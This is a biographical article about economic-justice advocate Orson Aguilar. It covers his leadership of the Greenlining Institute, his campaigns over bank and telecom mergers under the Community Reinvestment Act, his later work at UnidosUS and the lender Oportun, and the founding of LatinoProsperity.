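# Orson Aguilar: Career from the Greenlining Institute to LatinoProsperity

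## Early career and leadership of the Greenlining Institute

Orson Aguilar is an American economic-justice advocate. He spent about twenty years at the Greenlining Institute, a California nonprofit that presses companies and regulators to serve communities of colour, and led it for roughly the second half of that time, until April 2019. He later became founding president and chief executive of LatinoProsperity, an advocacy organisation focused on Latino families' wealth. Since October 2024 he has been a leading critic of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over its conversion (the change of a nonprofit, or a business it controls, into a for-profit company). He helps lead EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups formed over the dispute.

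In the MarketScale podcast interview *Leadership, LatinoProsperity, and the Power of Advocacy with Orson Aguilar*, Aguilar traced his advocacy to Boyle Heights, the working-class immigrant neighbourhood of Los Angeles where he grew up. He told the business magazine Hispanic Executive that in Boyle Heights "we all rented apartments and nobody had college degrees". The only professionals he met there were teachers and police officers. As a student at the University of California, Santa Cruz, he and some friends used a community centre to run an after-school club, with tutoring, for children from similar neighbourhoods.

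Aguilar earned a bachelor's degree in psychology, according to *Orson Aguilar*, a profile by GreenLatinos, an environmental group on whose board he has served. He then earned a master's degree at the University of Texas at Austin. GreenLatinos gives the subject as public policy, but Hispanic Executive, Climate One's *Orson Aguilar* and Greenlining all give it as public affairs. He also held a fellowship from the Congressional Hispanic Caucus Institute, which prepares young Latinos for public life. He has credited such programmes for disadvantaged students with making his career possible. Greenlining's own leadership academy was the one that led directly to a job.

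### What the institute does

Redlining is the practice of refusing loans, insurance or other services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives in them. The word refers to maps on which lenders, and in the 1930s a federal housing agency, marked these neighbourhoods in red. "Greenlining" means deliberately bringing investment into neighbourhoods that redlining had deprived of it.

The Greenlining Institute has given two accounts of when it began. Its *Our Legacy, Our Horizon* (2013), the programme of its twentieth annual conference, traced the idea to the mid-1970s, when African American, Asian American, Latino and disabled community leaders began working together. Six years later, its announcement of a new president described an informal multiethnic coalition of civil rights groups that began in the 1980s. The accounts may differ only because a loose alliance has no founding day. The coalition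 incorporated on 8 March 1993, according to the institute's *Greenlining's 25th Annual Economic Summit* (2018). Its founders were Robert Gnaizda and John C. Gamboa. The Washington Examiner's *Greenlining founders emerged from civil rights movement* (2010), a critical profile of the pair, argued that their good intentions had gone awry.

The coalition continued alongside the new institute. In 2013 it had nearly 40 member groups, including churches, chambers of commerce, housing developers, a rural legal-aid organisation and ethnic newspapers. The institute's staff could claim to speak for these groups, which was important because their main work was making requests of large companies.

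Greenlining's staff published research on who received money and who did not, and its lawyers argued cases before regulators. Stephanie Chen, a graduate of the institute's academy who ran the energy programme, litigated cases before the California Public Utilities Commission that affected billions of dollars in utility rates. The academy offered year-long paid fellowships and ten-week summer posts, and assigned each fellow to a policy team. Greenlining's leaders also negotiated with executives in person. At the 2013 conference, Aguilar moderated a lunch session on corporate responsibility whose speakers included the president of the utility PG&E and the head of government relations at Wells Fargo.

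He also joined the companies' own advisory bodies. By 2018 he sat on Bank of America's community advisory committee, and by the time he left the institute he had been invited to advise JPMorgan Chase, BBVA Compass and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. An advocate in such a role hears of plans early and can object before they are final, but risks losing that access by criticizing too harshly. Greenlining's account of these appointments does not address that problem. Hostile critics had a different complaint, calling the institute names such as "diversity cops" and "shakedown artists", which Aguilar listed in his 2013 welcome letter.

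### Bank mergers and the Community Reinvestment Act

The accusation that Greenlining shook companies down arose partly from how it dealt with banks. U.S. banks need federal permission to merge, and outsiders can take part in the approval process.

The buyer first files an application with the Federal Reserve if a bank holding company is making the purchase, with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency if the merged bank will have a national charter, or with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation for many state-chartered banks. Large deals often need more than one of these approvals. The buyer also publishes a notice of the deal, and the public can read most of the application.

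The regulator then applies tests that Congress wrote into the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 and the Bank Merger Act of 1960, and has since extended. It considers whether the merger would damage competition, whether the banks' finances and managers are sound, whether the banks have guarded against money laundering, and whether the combined bank would endanger the financial system. It must also apply a public-benefit test, which considers the "convenience and needs" of the communities that the bank will serve. Congress did not define that phrase closely, so the applicant and its opponents can both argue about branches, mortgages, small-business loans and fees.

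Much of that argument depends on the Community Reinvestment Act (CRA), a 1977 law under which regulators examine how well a bank serves lower-income areas. *Greenlining's 25th Annual Economic Summit* (2019), the programme for the Greenlining Institute's April conference, describes the CRA as a landmark law "passed to end redlining". The law's text, however, refers to low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods and sets no test for lending by race, though evidence of illegal discrimination can lower a bank's grade. Examiners give one of four grades, from "outstanding" down to "substantial noncompliance", and nearly all banks get one of the top two. A poor grade carries no fine, but when a bank applies to merge or open a branch, the regulator must consider its record.

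Anyone may send comments, usually within 30 days of the notice, though the regulator can extend the period. The bank can respond. If the comments raise serious questions, the regulator may ask the bank for more information and may hold a public meeting or hearing, where community groups and the bank's supporters testify. At the Federal Reserve, a substantive objection can also move the decision from a regional Reserve Bank to the Board of Governors in Washington.

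Regulators seldom refuse a merger on CRA grounds, so a community group's threat to block one is weak, and its leverage comes from causing delay. Every extra month costs the two banks money, unsettles their staff and customers, and brings them closer to the date on which either may withdraw from the deal. A hearing also puts the bank's lending record in the newspapers. It can therefore make sense for the buyer to settle with its critics by offering a community benefits commitment, a public pledge of lending, investment or services that companies often make while seeking merger approval. The pledge may set targets for mortgages to lower-income borrowers, grants to nonprofits, new branches, or supplier diversity (buying from businesses owned by minorities, women or other under-represented groups). In return, the critics may drop their objection or even write in support.

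Defenders say this is the only point at which lower-income neighbourhoods can bargain with a bank, while opponents say private groups are selling their silence. Banking law does not require a buyer to make such pledges, and the Federal Reserve does not enforce agreements between banks and community groups. Once the merger closes, the group loses most of its leverage until the bank next needs permission. A pledge's announced total may also include loans that the bank would have made anyway.

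In 2013 Aguilar credited the Greenlining Institute's twenty years of work with "literally trillions of dollars" in investment in underserved communities, but gave no breakdown. When the institute announced his departure in 2019, it said that its agreements with banks such as City National, Cathay Bank, Union Bank and Flagstar would bring in "tens of millions". The two statements cover different periods and probably count different things, and neither is a reliable measure of how much money reached anyone.

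### From the academy to the presidency

The board wrote in the April 2019 programme that Aguilar had joined through the leadership academy "more than 20 years ago". Greenlining counts its academy graduates from 1996, so he would have arrived between 1996 and early 1999. Hispanic Executive reports that he rose from program manager to president "in just over ten years" but gives no date for the first post.

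Aguilar's earliest dated title is associate director, which he held by January 2008. At the time, he was campaigning for AB 624, a California bill that would have made foundations with more than $250 million in assets disclose the racial and gender make-up of their boards and staff, along with their grants to organisations serving minority communities. LAist identified him as associate director in an interview about the bill. When the state Assembly voted for it, he said that Greenlining would also put pressure on Congress and the next US president, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *California Assembly Votes to Make Foundations Disclose Key Information on Diversity*.

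The campaign relied on Greenlining's research. *Funding the New Majority* (González-Rivera, Donnell and colleagues, 2008) examined 11,908 grants that the country's 25 largest independent foundations made in 2005. It counted a nonprofit as minority-led only if at least half of its staff and half of its board were minorities and its mission was mainly to serve minority communities. These groups received 12 per cent of the grants and 8 per cent of the money. Among California's ten largest foundations, the shares were higher, at 17.7 and 11.6 per cent.

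These figures measure who runs the organisations that get grants. A clinic with a mostly white board does not count towards them, even if most of its patients are Latino, and González-Rivera and colleagues said they had not tried to assess the effect of grants on minority communities as a whole. Aguilar was less careful in *Philanthropy's Race Problem* (2008), where he wrote that communities of colour had not received their fair share of the $42.9 billion that foundations gave in 2007, then conceded in the next sentence that no data for that year existed yet. His better argument was that foundations rejected the existing studies as unreliable but declined to supply the numbers that would have settled the matter, although they asked their own applicants for the same information.

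Foundations fought the bill. Adam Meyerson, president of the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of mostly conservative grant makers, argued that giving to particular causes must come from persuasion, not law. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Greenlining Foundation Grantmaking Racial Equality Reporting in California* acknowledged that the bill might have drafting flaws but held that it challenged foundations on whom they serve. According to Aguilar, philanthropy groups hired three lobbyists to kill the bill, and some foundations withheld money from organisations that supported it.

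The two sides settled in June 2008. Capitol Weekly's *Coto, non-profit foundations reach deal on diversity* reported that the bill's sponsor, Assemblyman Joe Coto, dropped it after talks with ten of the state's largest foundations. The foundations promised to produce a plan by the end of the year for investing millions of dollars in nonprofits led by or serving people of colour. Aguilar admitted that the details were vague. Greenlining had given up a disclosure rule that would have let outsiders check foundation giving every year, in return for a promise of money on terms the foundations would write. The deal closely resembles a bank merger settlement, except that the foundations faced the threat of legislation rather than delay.

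The dispute also helps to date Aguilar's promotion to executive director, probably around the turn of 2009. Gamboa was still signing as executive director in spring 2008. In November that year Aguilar co-signed a letter to *The Wall Street Journal*, which had accused Greenlining of "shaking down" foundations, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Urged to Provide More Data on Grants to Minority Groups* (2008) identified him as the "incoming executive director". He had the job by the time the Chronicle published *California Funds Pledge Millions to Aid Minorities*, an undated report on the foundations' plan, which included $10 million to train minority and grass-roots groups in management and leadership.

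Aguilar's title later changed from executive director to president. He was still executive director on 8 May 2015, when he opened the conference for which the Greenlining Institute's *#DiversityTrending* (2015) was the programme, but the institute's *Greenlining Economic Summit* (2016) lists him as president. The institute's farewell statements credit him with eleven years "as President". That count combines his time under both titles and is slightly too long, since eleven years before April 2019 was April 2008, when Gamboa still held the post. Hispanic Executive's "just over ten years" also makes better sense if "president" means the head of the organisation under either title, since counting back from the end of 2008 puts his job as program manager in about 1998, close to when he came through the academy.

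Greenlining's annual budget roughly doubled under Aguilar, from $3.5 million to $7.3 million by its own figures, and 43 fellows and 114 summer associates completed its academy. The institute opened the Greenlining 360 Center in downtown Oakland and rented more than half the building to other nonprofits as affordable offices or meeting space. Over 100 organisations held some 250 events there in less than two years. The institute also counted several state laws among the achievements of his tenure. It had worked with allies on two that directed money from California's carbon market to underserved communities, and on another that pressed large insurers to buy from diverse small businesses. The announcement does not separate Aguilar's part in these laws from that of his staff or of the legislators who carried the bills. Greenlining continued to grow after he left, spending $11.6 million in 2024,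 according to ProPublica's *Greenlining Institute*, a summary of its tax filings.

Aguilar left at the end of April 2019 without having chosen his next job. That month's conference programme already listed Preeti Vissa Kristipati as interim president. The board then chose Debra Gore-Mann, who had run the San Francisco Conservation Corps for four years and had earlier worked in investment banking. She was due to take over on 1 October 2019 as the institute's third permanent leader and the first woman to lead it permanently. She stayed until 2025, according to the State Bar of California's *Debra Gore*.

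## Campaigns over mergers, consumer protection and corporate conduct

Aguilar's best-documented campaign as head of Greenlining was against CIT Group's $3.4 billion purchase of OneWest Bank, announced in July 2014. CIT was a national commercial lender with an internet bank, and OneWest had 73 branches in Southern California. Both had come through the financial crisis with public help. CIT received $2.3 billion from the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the federal bank bailout, and filed for bankruptcy in 2009 without repaying it. OneWest began that year, when investors bought what was left of IndyMac, a mortgage lender whose collapse had cost the federal deposit insurance fund $13.1 billion, according to Asian Journal's *Filipinos demonstrate support*. The government agreed to cover part of the losses on the old loans. The merged company would have about $70 billion in assets, well over the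 $50 billion threshold for stricter federal supervision at the time.

Greenlining and its allies wanted a public hearing. They had failed to get one for PacWest's earlier merger with CapitalSource, which Greenlining opposed with the California Reinvestment Coalition, a statewide network of community groups. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation instead held a meeting for the bank and the two objectors. Greenlining's staff complained in *Greenlining Calls on Fed and FDIC to Not Accept Low Satisfactory CRA* (2014) that this could "in no way substitute for public hearings".

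The coalition requested hearings on the OneWest deal in its October 2014 letter, *Opposition to CIT Group application to acquire IMB and OneWest Bank*. In January 2015 OneWest's chief executive, Joseph Otting, set up a website that generated form letters urging regulators to approve the merger without a hearing, and supporters sent more than 2,000 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed to hold public hearing on pending OneWest-CIT merger* (2015). Opponents delivered petitions with more than 15,000 signatures. On 6 February the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced that they would hold a hearing in Los Angeles.

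### Aguilar's testimony on OneWest

About 111 people spoke at the hearing on 26 February 2015. Greenlining's two prepared statements are in a single file, Aguilar and Werblin's *Written Testimony of Orson Aguilar, Executive Director, The Greenlining Institute*, which is misdated 2014 at the top.

In his statement, Aguilar declared "strong opposition" to the merger and compared it to a telenovela. He said that CIT had failed to repay its bailout and now had enough money to buy a bank. He also attacked CIT's chief executive, John Thain, over office decoration and executive bonuses at his previous company, Merrill Lynch. Most of his seven points about OneWest concerned whom the bank served. He said it had foreclosed on about 35,000 families, including veterans and widows, but did not give a source or period for the figure. He said OneWest had closed branches and opened none in truly low-income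 areas, while courting the rich with an account that required a $50,000 balance. He complained twice that it had no supplier diversity programme, and the second time added that Greenlining had repeatedly asked for one.

CIT never repaid the bailout, but the OCC's *Application to Merge CIT Bank* (2015) noted that the bankruptcy had lawfully discharged the debt, wiped out the shareholders and brought in new owners and managers. Opponents counted only two of OneWest's 73 branches in low-income areas. The Federal Reserve replied in its approval order, published in *Legal Developments* (2015), that OneWest had inherited its network from failed banks. Examiners had looked at its branch closings in 2012 and found three consolidations and one relocation, all in upper-income areas.

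The Federal Reserve held that supplier diversity and the promotion of minority executives were outside the factors Congress allowed it to consider. Aguilar had therefore put much of his emphasis on things only the bank could give him, which makes more sense as a bargaining position than as a legal argument for denial.

Of the consumer-protection issues, foreclosure won Aguilar the most support among those present. Borrowers described lost paperwork and auctions they believed were illegal. Otting replied that other investors owned 92 per cent of the mortgages OneWest had serviced, and that their contracts governed how it treated borrowers. He also said the bank had completed more than 58,000 loan modifications and other alternatives to foreclosure in California. Regulators had already found fault with OneWest's foreclosure work. A 2011 federal order required the bank to hire an independent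 consultant, whose review covered more than 192,000 loan files from 2009 and 2010, and to pay borrowers harmed by its errors. Those borrowers had received about $12.25 million by June 2015. The review confirms that OneWest harmed some borrowers, but it can't confirm Aguilar's figure of 35,000, because it covered homes in the foreclosure process whether or not the families lost them.

### What Greenlining wanted from the bank

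Sasha Werblin, Greenlining's economic equity director, gave the second statement. She warned that the merger would create another bank too big to fail, but spent most of her time on the companies' community benefits commitment. She argued that it was too small and did little for home buyers in Los Angeles, although OneWest's examiners had identified affordable housing as a leading need there. The bank's later defence of its record partly supports her argument, since it told the Federal Reserve that it had made only 81 loans for buying single-family homes nationwide in 2012.

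Werblin then demanded a larger sum of money, a serious effort to serve minority-owned businesses, and "robust efforts" on diversity and inclusion. She also wanted OneWest to stop foreclosures and to lobby the federal housing department on behalf of surviving spouses and orphans.

That last demand concerned reverse mortgages, which let older homeowners borrow against their houses and usually fall due when the borrower dies. A spouse who is not on the loan can then lose the home. In the hearing transcript published by the Federal Reserve (2015), Karen Hunziker testified that a salesperson had told her to take her name off the title because she was only 60. Ten days after her husband died in May 2014, she said, OneWest demanded repayment and gave notice that it would begin foreclosure in 30 days. Otting said that OneWest had made no reverse mortgages since 2011, and that most complaints about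 its servicing were about the housing department's rules.

Werblin ended by saying she wanted to believe the merger was right for California's communities of colour, and that Greenlining would keep talking to the bank. Aguilar also sounded friendlier in person than in writing. "There is consensus around one thing: Joseph Otting is a great guy," he told the regulators, according to American Banker. He suggested that the merged bank put Latino and Filipino community leaders on its board. Greenlining did oppose the merger, but it was willing to drop its opposition in return for concessions.

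### The deal's supporters and the allegation about grants

Many community groups thought CIT and OneWest had already offered enough. The companies had pledged $5 billion over four years, including $3.8 billion in lending, and promised nonprofits $5 million a year. The National Asian American Coalition, the Los Angeles Latino Chamber of Commerce, the California Black Chamber of Commerce and a panel of pastors backed the merger. One of the pastors, Lee de Leon of Santa Ana, brought hundreds of letters from his congregation and said he had telephoned the opponents to hear their reasons before asking people to sign. He was impressed that a bank's chief executive, rather than a branch manager, had come to his city and kept coming back.

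Robert Gnaizda, Greenlining's co-founder, spoke on the same panel. He introduced himself by citing his past work at Greenlining and the law firm Public Advocates, but he was by then general counsel to the National Diversity Coalition, which had brought 225 community leaders to support the deal. He said that no large bank had done a good job by his standards in the previous six years, but he did not think this was a reason to stop banks from improving. He proposed that regulators approve banks that committed to doing better and then audit them. He also praised Aguilar's call for a Latino community leader on the board.

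A week after the hearing, Aguilar accused Otting of promising money to churches and community groups in exchange for this support. His email to regulators on 5 March, which the Federal Reserve (2015) released among the public comments, introduced a letter about Otting's "efforts to 'buy' community support". In the letter, addressed to Federal Reserve chair Janet Yellen and OCC head Thomas Curry, he asked regulators to publish a list of the nonprofits that OneWest had approached, along with its pending and planned grants. He also wanted Otting to sign a pledge not to punish groups that had opposed the merger. Aguilar had sought similar disclosure from foundations in 2008 through AB 624.

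American Banker reported that Greenlining was still trying to find out whether the grants favoured the deal's backers, so the letter was partly a request for evidence. OneWest officials did not return the newspaper's calls. Two leaders of the National Diversity Coalition objected that an investigation could endanger community groups' funding. Greenlining's other founder, John Gamboa, took Aguilar's side. He and another activist, Al Pina, wrote to Yellen and Curry that Otting had threatened to withhold grants from Greenlining and other opponents. Gamboa was not a neutral witness, since the group he then chaired shared Greenlining's street address in Berkeley.

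Nobody seriously disputed that OneWest had offered help to community groups. Numerous speakers at the hearing told the Los Angeles Times that they welcomed the substantial assistance the bank had promised them. The dispute was over whether the money was conditional on their support. The Federal Reserve did not settle this. It wrote in a footnote to its order that it considers every substantive comment "without regard to the commenters' motivation", so under that approach the answer to Aguilar's question would not have affected its decision.

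The regulators' counts nevertheless show how far the bank had shaped the apparent balance of opinion. About 2,177 people and groups supported the merger and 187 opposed it, but 2,093 of the supporters and 88 of the opponents had sent near-identical form letters. Without those letters, 84 supporters and 99 opponents remain. Neither total includes the petitions, which are just as easy to sign. Aguilar had complained about real groups with a financial reason to speak. Gonzalez-Brito (2020) later made a more serious accusation, testifying to the House of Representatives that the California Reinvestment Coalition had uncovered fabricated letters in support of the deal.

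### The conditional approval

Both agencies announced their approval on 21 July 2015. The same day, the OCC announced that it had ended the foreclosure order because it had decided that OneWest had met the order's terms (OCC, 2015). However, the OCC attached conditions to the merger, requiring the combined bank to write a new CRA plan within 90 days, post it online and ask for public comments. The plan needed measurable annual goals, with details of lending for affordable apartments and for small businesses in lower-income areas, and the bank had to report on its progress.

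Paulina Gonzalez, the coalition's executive director, told the Los Angeles Business Journal that she had never seen the OCC require so much, and credited public opposition. Wade Francis, a former bank examiner who ran a consulting firm in Long Beach, doubted that the opposition had made the difference. Gonzalez's explanation is more convincing, because the OCC asked for something close to what the objectors said was missing. But she also said that in October 2014 the OCC had put similar conditions on a merger between Valley National Bank and 1st United Bank, again after protests.

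The result was modest for Greenlining. The conditions, as the Federal Reserve summarised them, gave it a second chance to argue for more lending but did not halt foreclosures or address workforce diversity. CIT completed the purchase on 3 August, about five weeks after the latest date the companies had originally expected.

### City National and Royal Bank of Canada

City National Bank of Los Angeles, by contrast, contacted its critics early. When Royal Bank of Canada agreed to buy City National's parent company for $5.4 billion in January 2015, City National called Gonzalez the morning the news broke. Their negotiations produced a plan for $11 billion in lending, investment and donations over five years, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Bank Will Give In Order to Get*. The plan averaged $2.2 billion a year, compared with $1.25 billion from CIT and OneWest, which together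 would have slightly more deposits.

The total overstates what the merger added. City National had made a ten-year pledge in 2007 and, by its own account, invested $11.54 billion under it from 2008 to 2014, or about $1.65 billion a year. These figures come from the second approval order, in the Federal Reserve's *Legal Developments* (2015). If the bank had continued at that rate without the merger, it would have done three-quarters of the new plan's business anyway.

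The coalition endorsed the plan, but Greenlining announced on 23 April that it would not support the deal. It also joined other groups in seeking a public hearing. The last day for comments was 23 April, according to the Federal Register's *Formations of, Acquisitions by, and Mergers of Bank Holding Companies* (2015). Greenlining then withdrew its opposition. In a letter of 5 May, Aguilar and Werblin told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that they had "reached an agreement with both banks", according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Greenlining Institute Withdraws Opposition to City National CRA Plan*.

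As one example of the concessions, City National's general counsel, Michael Cahill, said the bank would direct more of its lending to development around rail and Metro stations, including loans to small businesses nearby, at Greenlining's request (Los Angeles Times, *City National Bank deal wins OK from a former foe*, 2015). The total stayed at $11 billion, so on this evidence Greenlining changed where some of the money would go but did not increase the amount. That is a reasonable result for twelve days of opposition, but much smaller than the $11 billion figure. The Federal Reserve approved the purchase on 7 October, noting that many commenters had withdrawn their comments after City National adopted its plan.

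### Whether such bargaining is legitimate

Greenlining's brief opposition revived the complaint that advocates oppose mergers to extract concessions from banks. Francis thought City National had made an honest effort and that further demands would discourage other banks from trying. "The approval process was never meant to be a hostage-taking situation," he said. He also asked when these groups had last filed a complaint outside a merger application.

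Gonzalez replied that the pressure was meant to produce a public plan against which anyone could later judge the bank. Advocates had the most leverage while a deal was pending, and she saw no reason to waste it. Her reply is persuasive on timing, since a bank's CRA record matters most when it applies to expand, but less so on why several groups should each get a turn. Once the coalition had its agreement, Gonzalez argued that City National did not need the scrutiny that OneWest had received.

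Bargaining also gave groups a stake in particular banks. The Los Angeles Latino Chamber of Commerce, whose website thanked OneWest for sponsorship, supported OneWest and fiercely opposed City National. In American Banker's *Regulators Need to Hold Community Groups Accountable, Too*, bank consultant Kenneth Thomas recalled a similar episode involving Greenlining. When Wells Fargo made a hostile bid for First Interstate in 1995, Greenlining was one of the few community groups in favour. More than 600 commenters opposed the bid and 135 supported it, and Thomas traced 120 of the supporting comments to Greenlining. He then found in tax filings that Greenlining had received significant contributions from Wells Fargo. The bank and the Federal Reserve refused to disclose the details, and Greenlining did not volunteer them.

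Thomas acknowledged that Greenlining had since changed its leadership and that Aguilar was not running it at the time. He wanted regulators to grant Aguilar's request and apply the same rule to every group that takes a position on a merger, including Greenlining. The rule would let regulators and the public see who had been paid before deciding how much weight to give their testimony, though banks could still reward their supporters.

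### Telecom mergers

Greenlining also fought mergers between phone and cable companies, where its staff lawyers did the documented work. When AT&T tried to buy T-Mobile in 2011, Enrique Gallardo and Paul Goodman argued before the California Public Utilities Commission that the deal would raise prices for people who relied on T-Mobile's cheaper plans. The merged company would have had 47 per cent of the state's wireless customers. If the commission approved the deal, they wanted conditions that included a fund to widen internet access and more buying from minority-owned suppliers. The companies dropped the merger before the commission ruled on these arguments. The commission's proposed *Decision Granting Compensation to the Greenlining Institute* would still have paid Greenlining $154,100.50 for its work. In its claim, Greenlining said the two lawyers worked with "minimal supervisory involvement",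 which is a good reason not to credit their arguments to Aguilar.

Goodman (2014) also wrote the *Petition to Deny of the Greenlining Institute* against Comcast's purchase of Time Warner Cable. He told the Federal Communications Commission that Comcast lacked the character the law required of a licence holder, because it had disclosed the unlisted phone numbers of more than 74,000 Californians. He also feared that Comcast would abandon Time Warner Cable's plan to offer Lifeline, a subsidised phone service for poor households. As with the banks, Greenlining left room to settle. It asked for conditions if the commission would not refuse the merger, and warned that its position might change. Comcast gave up the deal in April 2015.

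Greenlining opposed T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint, announced in 2018, but the deal went through. The Justice Department approved it in July 2019, three months after Aguilar left Greenlining. Goodman told the press that the institute was "profoundly disappointed" and that low-income customers would suffer. He doubted that DISH, the satellite company that was to buy some of the merged firm's assets, could replace Sprint as a competitor.

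## UnidosUS, Oportun and the founding of LatinoProsperity

After leaving Greenlining in April 2019, Aguilar joined UnidosUS, the largest Latino civil rights organisation in the United States, and then Oportun, a company that lends to people with little or no credit history. Innovate Public Schools, an education group whose board he joined in June 2022, listed the jobs in that order, with Oportun as his current employer. Luz Media, a site that has published his writing, reports that he has also been executive director of the UnidosUS Action Fund.

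Most of Aguilar's biographies give no dates, but Oportun's application for a bank charter helps date his move there. The company applied in November 2020, before he arrived, and withdrew the application in 2021. Aguilar spoke to Hispanic Executive about his new job while the application was pending, so he joined Oportun between late 2020 and the withdrawal. His first job at UnidosUS fell sometime between spring 2019 and his move to Oportun.

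The Action Fund post is harder to date, but it probably came after Oportun, because neither Innovate Public Schools nor GreenLatinos mentions it. The GreenLatinos biography dates from his time at UnidosUS. LatinoProsperity's tax return gives 2021 as the year it was formed, so it overlaps with at least one of these jobs.

At UnidosUS, Aguilar was a principal in the Office of Policy and Advocacy. He oversaw its Economic Policy Project, setting the project's research goals and its federal and state legislative goals. In January 2020 Eric Rodriguez, who headed the office, submitted *Why Latinos Will Lose Under the OCC and FDIC's Proposal* as testimony to a House subcommittee. The testimony opposed a plan to rewrite the rules of the Community Reinvestment Act. The plan's chief sponsor was Joseph Otting, the former head of OneWest, who by then ran the OCC. Aguilar had fought Otting five years earlier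 but may not yet have joined UnidosUS when Rodriguez submitted the testimony.

The Action Fund is UnidosUS's sister organisation for political work. US tax law bars charities such as UnidosUS from supporting candidates and limits their lobbying, but the Action Fund can lobby freely and take some part in elections.

### Oportun and its critics

Oportun, where Aguilar was senior director of public affairs, was his first private-sector employer. He told Hispanic Executive that the move was "a natural segue" because he had always argued for affordable credit for families like his own. Most lenders rely on credit scores, which people who have never borrowed do not have. Oportun uses its own statistical models to judge such applicants, and presents its loans as cheaper than payday loans and as a way for customers to build a credit record. By mid-2021 it had made more than 4 million loans worth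 over $10 billion, or roughly $2,500 each. It was also federally certified as a community development financial institution (CDFI), a lender that mainly serves disadvantaged communities.

A national bank charter would have let Oportun take deposits and lend nationwide under one federal regulator, the OCC, instead of under each state's lending laws. Aguilar's job was to track federal policy, maintain relations with interested groups and find common ground with consumer advocates. Because the public can object to a charter application, much as it can to a bank merger, he now had to deal with groups like the one he used to lead, this time on behalf of the applicant.

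Many of them objected to Oportun's lawsuits against its own customers. On 28 July 2020 the company announced that it would drop all its pending suits and cap interest on new loans at 36 per cent, which consumer advocates regard as the standard for small personal loans. The Texas Tribune (2020) reported that the announcement came after reporters from ProPublica and the Tribune began asking questions. Oportun also promised to pause new suits temporarily and to cut its rate of filing by more than 60 per cent. Its chief executive, Raul Vazquez, wrote that "we can do better" and acknowledged that the company had become the top filer in small claims courts in both Texas and California.

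The two newsrooms published their main investigation a month later. They calculated that Oportun had sued so often that it would remain among the most litigious debt collectors in Texas even after the promised cut, according to The Texas Tribune. Oportun did not dispute the number of lawsuits. It answered the detailed findings with a one-paragraph statement that called the company a "responsible lender" and pointed to its high repayment rate and few complaints. A lender with many small loans will go to small claims court more often than one with a few large loans, so a high count does not by itself prove that the loans were bad.

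All this happened before Aguilar arrived, but the criticism continued after the company promised to change. The consumer group Center for Responsible Lending (2021) counted at least 23,500 lawsuits by Oportun in California's ten most populous counties in 2019 and more than 13,000 in 2020. The halt to new filings probably accounts for part of the drop. The Texas Tribune (2021) reported that by March 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that polices consumer lending, was investigating the company, and advocates were complaining that its reforms did not go far enough. A year later, the Center for Responsible Lending (2022) still argued that the lawsuits had undermined Oportun's stated mission.

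When Oportun withdrew its charter application, the Center for Responsible Lending and its allies welcomed the decision in a joint statement. The signatories included the California Reinvestment Coalition, Greenlining's partner in the OneWest fight. The groups said that some borrowers were still waiting in early 2021 for Oportun to drop its debt suits against them, and that such a suit can count against an immigrant applying for permanent residence or citizenship. They also accused the company of seeking another way around state law through MetaBank, which already had a national charter. MetaBank was the official lender on Oportun's loans in nine more states. Critics call this arrangement "rent-a-bank" because it can let a company make loans that state law would otherwise forbid.

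Hispanic Executive's profile of Aguilar mentions neither the lawsuits nor the federal investigation. He had no part in the decisions that led to the 2020 reporting, but he chose to represent the company afterwards, while several Latino organisations were opposing it. A defender could reply that an advocate can do more to improve a lender from the inside, but there is too little evidence of what Aguilar did at Oportun to test that.

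### The letter on automated lending

Aguilar told Hispanic Executive that Oportun and the National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), a network of more than 600 community groups, had issued a joint statement on fair lending in an increasingly automated financial system. He was almost certainly referring to a letter of 29 June 2021 to the CFPB, which NCRC (2021) sent with six financial technology companies: Oportun, Affirm, LendingClub, PayPal, Square and Varo Bank.

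The letter concerned disparate impact, a legal doctrine under which a lender can break the law without intending to discriminate. If a lender's rule makes no mention of race but turns down far more Latino applicants than white ones, the lender must show that the rule serves a genuine business need. Even then, the lender can lose if another rule would meet the same need with less harm. AI makes the doctrine harder to apply because a lending model may use thousands of variables, and some can act as stand-ins for race.

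NCRC and the companies made five requests of the CFPB. They asked it to state that disparate impact applies to AI models and the unconventional data they use, and to write the business-need test, including the search for a less discriminatory model, into its regulations. They also asked it to clarify how large a difference in loan decisions could count as discrimination, when and how lenders must look for alternative models or data, and how much demographic information lenders may collect to check their own results. Federal rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants their race except on mortgages, which makes a biased model difficult to detect.

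Many financial institutions dislike the doctrine, as American Banker's *Fintechs Seek CFPB Guidance on Making AI-Based Lending Fair* (2021) noted, but the six companies publicly committed to uphold it. They also stood to gain, since clear rules would make it easier to defend a model that met them. The requests covered who gets a loan but not what happens to borrowers who fall behind. That January, NCRC had written that Oportun's debt collection practices "fall short of the expectations of a CDFI", according to San Antonio Current's *A lender sued thousands of lower-income Latinos during the pandemic* (2021).

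Aguilar described the partnership as a success, and said both sides wanted to be sure that "we're always responsible for our credit decisions". His part in it is uncertain, because Ezra Garrett, a senior vice president, spoke for Oportun in the announcement, and Aguilar may have joined the company only shortly before. Oportun and UnidosUS, his employers past and present, both joined MoreThanFair, a group that promotes well-tested AI in lending, according to American Banker's *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

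### A very small organisation

LatinoProsperity aims to close the wealth gap between Latino and white families through research and advocacy on national, state and local policy. It existed on paper from 2021 but had little recorded financial activity until 2024, when it held a launch event in Los Angeles for just over 50 people. Guests included Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, whose office oversees the state's charities and so had a say in OpenAI's conversion.

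The group's 2024 tax return, which Siviq reproduces, lists revenue of $433,063, all from contributions, and spending of $79,893. Greenlining's budget when Aguilar left was about ninety times that spending. LatinoProsperity had no employees. It paid Aguilar $20,000, hired a handful of consultants, and classed only $8,192, all for conferences and meetings, as programme costs. It ended the year with $397,019 in cash. Aguilar began his challenge to OpenAI from LatinoProsperity that October.

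The return lists Aguilar and all ten other board members as working one hour a week, which looks like a default entry. It also counts all eleven as independent, although the tax authority's definition excludes directors paid as officers. One of the other ten is an Eric Rodriguez, very probably the UnidosUS executive.

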